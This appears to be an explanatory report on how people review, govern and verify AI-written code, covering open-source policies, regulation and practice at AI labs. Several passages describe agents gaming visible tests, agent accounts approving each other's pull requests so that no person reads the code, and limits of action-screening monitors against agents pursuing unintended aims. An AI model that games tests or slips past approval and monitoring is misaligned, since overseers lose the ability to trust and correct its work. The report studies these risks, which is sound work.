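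The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed generated input into part of a library. Anthropic turned the outcome each test was meant to check into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning or read the 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

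EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 fuzz-test programs would finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing could never try every such input. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also found and patched bugs.

The libraries may still have bugs despite the proofs. The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the test programs reach, and only programs that do one thing at a time on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. A library can also finish normally and still return the wrong answer. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version. Claude could not prove some targets.

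Other projects go beyond some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a security firm's proof about a complete program for x86 chips, which are much more widely used than RISC-V chips. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's AI agents proved central security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals current keys cannot read past messages. These properties are much closer to what Signal's users need than a guarantee against crashes.

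However, someone has to decide what to prove. The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines that a machine can check, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the chip behaves. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The proof checker will not detect mistakes in those 26,000 lines, so they most need human review.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how a proof can go wrong. A researcher gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51, to see whether the tool would translate it faithfully into formal language. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and in logic a claim that covers no cases counts as true, so a proof checker would accept the translation. Tolmach and Klaus work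 for a company that sells verification, so they benefit from the view that it requires expertise, but the example is easy to check.

### What still needs a person

AI reviewers could plausibly take over much of the search for defects, especially as models improve. It is less plausible that they could decide what the code is for, which problems matter most and which risks to accept. Some practitioners whose views Agarwal and colleagues collected go further and argue that AI reviewers can take over code review entirely.

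A clearly stated purpose would make the automated checks more useful. If the product manager writes that the limit must stop anyone from flooding a customer's inbox, the agent can test requests from many connections, and an AI reviewer can check the code against that purpose. The person then needs to check that the tests or the formal specification express the purpose, which may take less time than reading every line.

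Priorities depend on circumstances that are often missing from the code. In the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, developers postponed 25 suggestions and rejected 19 because they had accepted a trade-off. The shop might likewise want a crude limit today, while customers are still receiving hundreds of emails, even if the email code does need the rewrite that an AI reviewer suggests. Reviewers also have to decide where to spend their time. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes tools that mark the riskier parts of a change, because AI-written code looks equally reliable throughout. Such tools could help, but how much a failure matters depends partly on the business.

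Even the correct reset limit carries a risk. If the shop allows each customer five reset requests an hour, an attacker can use up all five and stop the real customer from resetting their password. An AI reviewer may well point this out and suggest ways to reduce the problem, but someone at the shop still has to choose between more unwanted emails and more locked-out customers. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide what to merge, because these tools miss about two thirds of known defects. Better models will weaken that argument, but the shop would still have to make this choice even if an AI reviewer found every defect.

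## What rules keep a person answerable for AI-written code?

Most written rules on AI-written code make the person who submits it answerable for it, and some also require that person to read it. Few include a way to check that the person did. Many companies must also follow the payment-card industry's security standard or the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, neither of which requires a person to read the code.

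Open-source projects are the easiest to compare because they publish their rules. Some refuse AI-written code, and others accept it on conditions.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions created with the help of AI language tools. It cited copyright, quality and ethics, and said it could revisit the ban if a tool without those problems appeared. NetBSD, another volunteer-run operating system, adopted a slightly softer rule the following month. It presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", meaning its legal origin is in doubt, and developers need written approval from the project's core team before they commit any.

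A ban on AI-written code spares reviewers from judging how well a contributor understood the code. It also gives the project clear grounds for removing a change if the contributor admits to using AI. But a project cannot reliably detect AI-written code, so a ban mostly binds people who are willing to follow it. Improvements in models since 2024 have also weakened the objection based on code quality, though not the one based on copyright.

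Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. Several of the largest projects allow them.

### Permission with conditions

LLVM, a project that makes compilers (programs that turn source code into something a computer can run), lets contributors use any tool as long as there is a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it, and they should be able to answer questions about it during review. In an earlier draft, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2025), LLVM told them to "review, test, and understand everything you submit". The final wording is less demanding but easier to apply, because reviewers can check whether contributors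 answer questions but can't observe whether they understand the code.

LLVM adopted the policy after a rise in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025, according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy is mainly meant to protect reviewers' time, and its "golden rule" is that the benefit of a change must outweigh the effort of reviewing it. Maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can label a change that fails this test "extractive" and ask the contributor to justify it, shrink it or make it more useful. If that doesn't help, moderators can lock the discussion.

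LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, and review bots that post comments nobody has checked. It has made one exception, for a bot that maintains a particular set of build files. Posch reports that the Linux kernel project, by contrast, has introduced an AI reviewer called Sashiko, and that developers run several models on each proposed change to filter out problems the AI has invented.

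Fedora, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, has a shorter policy. In *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, Brooks (2025) writes for the project's council that contributors vouch for the "quality, license compliance, and utility" of what they submit. Rocky Linux's *ai contribution policy* uses nearly the same words. Both policies treat the contributor as the author of everything submitted, even if AI wrote it. Fedora also allows reviewers to use AI, but it must not be the sole or final judge of a contribution, according to Slashdot's *Fedora Approves AI-Assisted Contributions*.

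| Project | AI-written code | What the contributor must do | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Forbidden | Avoid it | Not applicable |
| NetBSD | Forbidden without written approval | Get approval before committing | Part of asking for approval |
| LLVM | Allowed | Read and review all of it, and be able to answer questions | Required for substantial AI content |
| Fedora | Allowed | Vouch for quality, licence and usefulness | Required when a significant part comes unchanged from a tool |
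| Linux kernel | Allowed | Review all of it, check the licence and sign off | No label since October 2026, but maintainers still want to know |

Other projects restrict who may submit code instead of how they write it. In early 2026 the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a system that requires a trusted member to vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. GitHub added settings that let a project limit pull requests to its collaborators or turn them off. These rules are much easier to enforce, since a project can see who sent a change but not how they wrote it. But the rules also shut out careful newcomers. LLVM instead tries to protect newcomers by forbidding AI on the simple tasks it sets aside for them to learn from.

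### What a Linux sign-off certifies

Every change to the Linux kernel carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by", followed by a person's name and email address. With that line the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the project adopted in 2004, after the company SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. The full text is in the Linux kernel's guide to submitting patches. The contributor certifies that one of the following is true:

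- They wrote the change, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the licence shown in the file.
- It is based on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable open-source licence.
- Someone else who certified the same thing gave it to them, and they have not altered it.

They also agree that the record of their contribution is public and permanent. Maintainers who pass the change along add their own sign-offs, so the project can trace who handled it.

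The sign-off concerns the right to contribute the code. It does not certify that the code works or that the contributor understood it. A separate "Reviewed-by" line records that someone examined the change technically and thinks it is sound, but it comes with a statement that the reviewer does not guarantee the code will work.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits AI-written code to review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. AI agents must not sign off, because "only humans can legally certify" the sign-off statement. A certificate is useful because somebody is answerable for it. A model owns no rights in the code and has no legal standing, so nobody could be held responsible if the statement turned out to be false.

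But a person may not be able to tell whether the promise is true either, because a model can reproduce code from its training data without naming the source. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, uses the same certificate as Linux but decided in June 2025 to decline AI-generated contributions because the legal status of a model's output was too unclear for a contributor to certify. The Linux kernel leaves that risk with the person who signs, and so does LLVM, whose policy adds that regenerating copyrighted material with AI does not remove the copyright.

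The kernel's guidance also requires an AI assistant that looks for bugs to try to reproduce the bug, write a fix, test it, and state what it could not test. The assistant must then leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes.

### Why the kernel dropped its AI label

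For most of 2026 the Linux kernel project also asked contributors to disclose their use of AI, and most of them apparently did not. Its guidance, merged on 10 February, asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. Sasha Levin, who led the effort, had promised to put the rules in writing but not to enforce them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

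In the mailing-list thread *Simplify attribution*, the kernel's documentation maintainer, Jonathan Corbet (2026), recalled that the label had two purposes. It would let the project find the code a particular model had helped to write if a court ruled against that model on copyright, or if the model proved prone to a certain type of security flaw. Corbet could not guess whether the label would ever prove useful for either purpose.

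Many contributors may not have known about the rule. At the end of March, the kernel's main guide for contributors still did not mention it, and Corbet proposed adding a pointer. By 1 July, 706 changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2 carried the label, about 5% of the total. Corbet argued that the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

The project first tried a simpler label, "Assisted-by: LLM", which Corbet circulated later that month because some developers disliked giving AI companies free advertising in the kernel's permanent history. He noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting changes. The published counts therefore miss some contributors who disclosed their AI use.

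In the next version, 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%, had the label, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. His guess was about people rather than changes, but if 90% of changes had also involved AI, only about one in nine of those would have carried the label. The true compliance rate could be a good deal higher, because someone who used a model once to tidy up a message would count as a user. It was still low enough that a reviewer could infer almost nothing from a missing label.

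At a meeting in Prague on 8 October, leading maintainers agreed to abandon the label. Some contributors had avoided it because they feared a backlash, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought many were ashamed to admit using AI. This fits the experiments in which people expected colleagues to think less of them for using AI. One developer, Thomas Gleixner, half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" label instead, and another said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping.

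Laurent Pinchart disagreed that poor compliance was a reason to give up, arguing that the project still needed to set clear expectations. In an earlier message, Pinchart (2026) had pointed to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, which requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids them from crediting the AI as a co-author. That policy addresses the complaint about advertising, but not Vlastimil Babka's objection in the same discussion, quoted by Stoakes (2026), that nobody can enforce disclosure because contributors can deny having used AI.

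Linux maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, so the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) goes a little too far. The meeting suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The kernel's separate guidance on generated content is unchanged, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Maintainers may also ask for extra testing of tool-generated patches, give them lower priority or reject them, as The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* describes.

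A cover letter can help the reviewer today, but it is less useful to someone who investigates a flaw years later. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a defect. That is true, but the history was already a poor guide because most AI users left out the label. The post also argues that hiding which parts are AI-generated will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States. This seems too strong, because the Copyright Office guidance that the post quotes lets people claim copyright in their own contributions, and the kernel contains decades of human-written code.

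### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. In 2019 the project began paying people who found flaws, and it eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. Before 2025, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% during 2025. Many of the rest confidently described flaws that did not exist, and were apparently written by AI and sent in by people who had not checked them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, stopped the payments at the end of January 2026.

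Rules about responsibility had not been enough. In May 2025 Stenberg had started asking reporters whether they had used AI and threatened to ban anyone who sent in worthless AI-written reports. But reporters risked only losing an account, while the maintainers had to spend hours disproving each claim. Ending the payments removed much of the incentive to send such reports.

By spring 2026, though, Stenberg was describing far fewer worthless reports and a flood of good ones, many made with AI, which took up hours of his day. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments, because the models were also getting better. Some earlier AI-assisted reports had also been good. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems found with AI tools, and it led to dozens of fixes.

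### Rules built into company tools

Few companies publish their rules, and few respondents to LeadDev's survey reported clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. In many companies, the most definite rules are probably the settings of the code-hosting service. The online shop, for example, could require one approval for any change and make its security engineers the code owners for everything to do with logging in. The password-reset form could then not reach the shared code until one of those engineers approved it, unless someone with permission bypassed the rule.

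GitHub does not let the author of a pull request approve it. When GitHub introduced its coding agent in May 2025, it barred the agent from approving or merging its own pull requests and, by default, required a person to start the automated checks on them.

These limits apply only to actions that GitHub records as an agent's. Many agents run on a developer's own computer and use the developer's account, so GitHub records their work as the developer's. A second person still has to approve the pull request, but an agent with that access could approve a colleague's pull request, and GitHub would record it as a human approval. If two developers let their agents approve each other's pull requests, the code would satisfy every setting without anyone having read it. A company can prevent this by giving agents separate accounts that lack permission to approve.

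### Did Amazon require senior engineers to sign off?

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. An internal briefing reportedly listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

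Amazon disputed the report, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, Amazon said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal document. The sign-off rule is known from press accounts of internal messages, not a published policy, so its exact scope and duration are uncertain.

A month earlier, the Financial Times and Amazon had disagreed in much the same way about an interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. The newspaper linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blamed a person who had given the tool broader access than intended, but still responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone could get access to live systems.

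Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are largely compatible. Giving an agent too much access, or trusting its advice, is both a human error and a problem with how people use AI. Requiring a senior engineer's approval could help in either case, if that engineer has time to review the change. If junior engineers produce three times as many changes, the same few people have to approve them all, and evidence from the company studied by He and colleagues suggests that they would approve many of the extra changes without comment.

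### What the payment-card standard requires

Organisations that handle payment-card data must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card companies impose through contracts. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, covers code review in two requirements that have been mandatory since version 3.2.1 expired on 31 March 2024.

Requirement 6.2.3 applies to software that a company writes itself or has written for it. The company must review the software before release to find and correct possible security flaws. The review must check that the code follows secure coding guidelines and look for existing and emerging types of flaw.

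PCI DSS does not require a human to read the code. Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only if a company reviews code manually. In that case, the reviewer must know review techniques and secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release. A company that relies on automated review does not have to meet these conditions, so the standard has stricter rules for human reviewers than for software.

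The standard does require a human decision. Under requirement 6.5.1, authorised parties must approve changes to live systems, and the company must document the approval. But a manager can approve a release based on a scanner's report. The standard has no separate rule for AI-written code and does not define who the author is when an agent wrote it. The natural reading is that the author is the developer who gave the agent the task, so that developer would not be allowed to act as the manual reviewer.

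### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software products sold in the EU. It places its main duties on manufacturers, meaning the companies or people who market a product under their own name. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages:

| From | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents |
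| 11 December 2027 | Meet the remaining requirements, including secure design, risk assessment and handling of flaws |

A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and take due care when they build in other people's components. They will have to deal with flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

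The Act requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, which is the closest it comes to requiring code review, but it does not specify that a person must do them. It has provisions for products that are themselves high-risk AI systems, but it treats a flaw in AI-written code like any other, so a company cannot escape its duties by blaming the model. Volunteers who write open-source code without any commercial activity are generally outside the Act, so a company that builds their code into a product is responsible for that code too.

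The online shop's website would probably not count as a product under the Act, but an app the shop distributes to customers could. The law would then hold the shop responsible, and the shop would decide whether any of its developers had to read the code.

### Does being responsible make people read the code?

Nearly all these rules share one principle, that whoever submits the code is responsible for it. Torvalds expects contributors to "understand what they are doing" and does not care which tools they use. The principle is attractive because it doesn't require detecting AI use and still applies when new kinds of tools appear. It makes the submitter answerable for mistakes but doesn't ensure that they, or anyone else, understood the code.

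Its defenders can reply that people behave differently when they expect to answer for the result, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had participants do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid. The participants were not programmers and the aid was much simpler than a coding agent, but people worry about the same over-reliance with AI-written code.

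However, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a research review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), found that accountability encourages careful thought only under certain conditions. It works best when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a judgement to a well-informed audience whose opinion they cannot guess. LLVM's expectation that contributors can answer a reviewer's questions comes close to meeting these conditions, but a signature alone does not, because the signer may never be asked about it.

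The threat of blame is also a weak incentive if developers are rarely blamed. Suppose one change in 50 contains a serious flaw, and people eventually trace one in ten of those flaws back to the author. A developer who never reads the agent's code would be blamed about once in 500 changes. If reading a change takes 20 minutes, reading all 500 would take about 167 hours. A developer with a weekly target for merged pull requests can easily decide that the risk is worth taking. The risk is even smaller for an anonymous contributor who can open a new account.

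Many reviewers told Newman and colleagues that plenty of authors cannot explain the code they are responsible for. Responsibility also does not prevent someone from checking the code and wrongly concluding that it is fine. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the developers who missed a hidden defect were confident in their solution, so they could have accepted responsibility for it in good faith.

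Even an expert who takes full responsibility for code needs someone else to review it. Few people understand the kernel better than Torvalds or are more answerable for it. In October 2026 he used Claude Code to write a set of changes that addressed an old performance problem in the kernel. He directed the work and ran the speed tests himself. According to the New Stack report that Slashdot quotes, other developers then found a race condition in the code and raised concerns about how it reclaimed memory.

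Some kernel developers have wanted a stricter rule. In July, during the debate over the label, Chehab (2026) proposed forbidding vibe-coded patches and requiring submitters to understand what they send. A project could enforce the second requirement by asking questions, as LLVM does, or by testing contributors more formally, as some researchers now propose. Both methods require reviewers to spend time finding out what the author knows, and reviewers' time is what projects have least of. Although every patch should have had a person's sign-off, one reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code stepped down, complaining that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

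## Where have people stopped reading the code, and what replaces it?

Some teams no longer expect a person to read most of their code. Most of these teams are at the leading AI labs or at small companies that have built their whole process around coding agents. Very few have made this a written rule, and much of the evidence is company statistics and employees' remarks, which are easy to mistake for policy. Unlike vibe coders in Karpathy's original sense, these teams replace reading with other checks.

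### A team that forbids human review

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's servers and databases. In February 2026 it described how a team of three, formed in July 2025, worked under two rules: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The engineers write specifications, along with scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do. Agents write the code, run it and revise it until the scenarios succeed.

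The team hides the scenarios from the coding agents, because an agent that can see its tests may write code that passes them and does little else, such as a login check that always succeeds. The team then uses a model to assess whether each result would satisfy the user. It also had agents build imitations of the outside services its software connects to, such as Slack and Jira, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disrupting the real services.

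This method saves engineers' time but uses a lot of computing. StrongDM suggested that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. Over 250 working days that comes to $250,000, roughly what another engineer might cost.

The company explained its method but gave no catch rate, which customers of a security company would particularly want to know. Hidden scenarios also cover only behaviour that somebody thought to describe. If nobody wrote a scenario in which a dismissed employee tries an old login, the team could easily miss that it still works.

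### What the AI labs report

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before Claude Code's release in February 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites the company's securities filing, which put Claude's share of code contributions that month at over 90%. The two figures may not be comparable, since the May figure covers only lines merged into production.

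The amount of code matters more here than the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The filing gives a figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter, though it may use a different measure. At the same reading speed, an engineer who spent an hour a day reading code in 2024 would need eight hours at the lower rate and more than 45 at the higher one, so at the higher rate engineers can't be reading every line, even if policy requires it.

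In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic described engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work and called human review a new bottleneck, so people were evidently still reviewing some code. But the only review it described as a standard step before merging was by an automated Claude reviewer, and it did not report what share of changes a person also read.

Anthropic's advice to customers is more explicit. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (SDLC is short for "software development lifecycle") recommends layers of review by agents, with human review "reserved for regulated and critical code". It presents this as one end of a range and places most organisations in the middle. Anthropic sells the agents that would do the reviewing, so it benefits if customers follow the advice.

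Employees have gone further than these documents. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published "Steps of AI Adoption" on X and wrote that Anthropic was "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, people at step 3 manage by exception, stepping in only when something looks wrong. At step 4, Claude itself starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Cherny is well placed to know how Anthropic works, but his post describes a direction and is not binding.

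The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in a personal statement on AI risk, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam meant this as a warning, and thought that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. A colleague who posts as "roon" recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Neither remark is evidence of what OpenAI requires. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by contrast, said in an official speech in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it.

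Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude also "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. On the scale used, which the research group Epoch AI developed, Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. None of the work was fully autonomous, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). However, Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. The 26% therefore does not measure how much of the work people checked closely or how much went unread.

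### What people read instead

In Anthropic's playbook, people read documents written before the code. In one example, an insurer's customers phone to ask about their claims. An employee describes the problem to Claude, which drafts a page covering the problem, the proposed outcome, the constraints and any open questions, such as whether outside loss adjusters also need access. The employee corrects the draft. Once the product owner accepts it, Claude turns it into a specification and marks where company policies conflict.

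An engineer then has Claude write a plan that lists the files to change, the order of work and the tests that will prove the result. The plan should be clear enough that an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry it out. This restores some of the early design discussion that reviewers told Newman and colleagues they were losing. But if Claude misunderstands the problem and nobody notices while correcting its drafts, the mistake can end up in the specification, plan, tests and code. StrongDM's hidden scenarios offer some protection because people write them separately.

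Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let those bugs through, so this is a gain, but the other two thirds would still have reached users.

Teams can limit the harm from remaining faults by releasing the new version to a small share of customers first. If fewer of them manage to look up their claims, the team can withdraw the new version before everyone else is affected. In the playbook, agents continue to monitor the software after the full release, and when a measurement leaves its permitted range, they diagnose the problem and write a new request for a fix. These checks work well for faults that change something the team measures. But a page that shows customers their own claims correctly, and would also show them a stranger's if they altered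 the web address, could pass every stage.

Some companies use automated checks to focus human review rather than replace it. Engineers at Figma, which makes design software, automate routine checks and concentrate on function and intent, according to a summary of a 2026 conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026).

Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a progression from steering an agent, to giving it a limited task, to running many agents and stepping in when something goes wrong. People can make this change without ever deciding to stop reading the code. A practitioner's blog post, *ai manager styles from full visibility to pure outcomes*, observes that after an agent has handled a hundred edits correctly, people stop watching each one. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that gets 3% of its edits wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting a hundred right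 in a row. At 1,000 edits a week, that agent would introduce about 30 faults. The post recommends continuing to approve every step for production infrastructure and security-sensitive code.

### How good is the monitoring?

Anthropic also monitors its agents as they work. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026, and that software screened every action before an agent carried it out. The software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions that month, which works out at over 21,000.

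The number of blocked actions does not show how many harmful ones got through. This screening is also a poor substitute for code review, because an agent can write a faulty reset form without attempting anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull request reviews as a safeguard separate from the software that blocks actions and the monitoring that examines them afterwards.

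Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report led outside reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

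METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it did not test the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. The doubts concern agents that act against their developers' wishes rather than ordinary bugs. They still matter to a team that has stopped reading its code, because a human reader might notice sabotage that the monitor missed. The problem may get worse, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found signs in its tests that newer systems are losing some of the properties that make them possible to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

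### Is AI-written code like a compiler's output?

A common argument for leaving AI code unread is that programmers already rarely read what a compiler produces. The compiler translates their code, written in a language such as C, into instructions for the processor. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand, and some distrusted the first compilers. On this view, a prompt is the new source code, and reading the Python that a model produces will soon seem as odd as reading a compiler's output does now.

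The comparison with compilers is weakest on how precisely the input's meaning is defined. The C standard defines what a valid program must do, so a compiler's translation is usually either right or wrong. "Reset links should expire" has no such definition. The links could expire after ten minutes, after a day, on first use, or when the customer requests another. A better model will more often pick what the shop wants, but the request still leaves the choice open. Removing randomness would not solve this, because a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could still give the wrong one.

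Programmers who use a compiler keep the source code and can discard the compiled program, because compiling again restores it. Many teams that use agents instead keep the output and lose the prompts. The next agent works from the existing code, which remains the only complete record of what the program does. Anthropic's playbook has teams store the specification and plan with the code and update the plan when the code departs from it. But if an agent rebuilt the program from those documents alone, the new version would probably differ wherever they left out a detail.

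*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found by feeding compilers randomly generated programs. People still trust compilers, partly because so many others use the same one that somebody else has usually met a bug first. A function that an agent wrote this morning hasn't been tested by other users in this way, even if millions of people use the model that wrote it.

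Specifications and tests can supply much of the missing definition, especially when an older program already gives the right answers. A company moving its billing system to a new language can run both versions on last year's invoices and compare every total. The agent's job is then close to a compiler's, and reading each line may add little. Formal specifications, like those for Signal, can settle some questions more firmly.

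New features are harder to check because there is no older version to compare them with. Someone has to decide what the program should do, and a specification that settled every detail would take nearly as much work to write and check as the program itself. In practice, people leave details open and trust the agent to fill them in sensibly. That may be reasonable for the layout of a settings page, but not for rules on who can open another customer's account.

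### Taking over when something breaks

People who have not read the code may still have to repair it. Bainbridge described this difficulty for industrial plants and aircraft in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). People supervising an automated system cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice if an alarm fails.

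Taking over is even harder because operators who are out of practice also lack a current picture of what the system is doing. Operators tend to be needed in unusual situations, which require more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it themselves, but their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

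Engineers who manage agents by exception are in much the same position. One Anthropic employee, speaking personally, described days when "everything breaks" and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". But unlike a pilot, engineers can often return to the last working version and investigate at leisure, and they can ask a model to explain the code. This helps less if the fault has already damaged customers' data, or if the model's explanation is wrong and nobody can tell.

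*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people who work with AI acquire the skills they would need. The study came from Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want a negative result. The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone completed two short tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio and on reading and debugging code.

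Participants with the assistant scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill an engineer most needs when an agent's code fails. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it do most of the writing or debugging generally scored below 40%, while those who asked about concepts or had it explain the code scored 65% or more. Each of these groups had only a few people, and participants chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may simply have been more eager to learn.

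The experiment measured what people learned in about an hour, so it cannot show whether experienced engineers lose skills over several years. It supports Bainbridge's worry that new operators won't develop skills more than her worry that experienced ones will lose them. The effect could be larger with current agents, which leave people less to do, or smaller for engineers who study the result afterwards. But a company that needs people to step in can't assume they will learn enough just by supervising.

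### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose that labs check understanding directly through "comprehension audits." An auditor picks a substantial piece of work, which may include hundreds of commits, such as a new training method or an added dataset. The people who directed the work and accepted the results then answer questions about it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They get little notice and can use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers.

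The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. They expect a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behavior and the process behind it, but only good familiarity with experimental findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field often can't. The team answers collectively, so for each important aspect, at least one member has to know the answer. The auditors assess what the team understood when it approved the work, so studying it afterwards should not help.

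| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Pass | Work continues, perhaps with optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A manager must fix a gap in a less critical area by a deadline |
| Failure | The lab pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem |
| Repeated failures, or one in a critical system | The unit loses permission to release and must withdraw affected releases |
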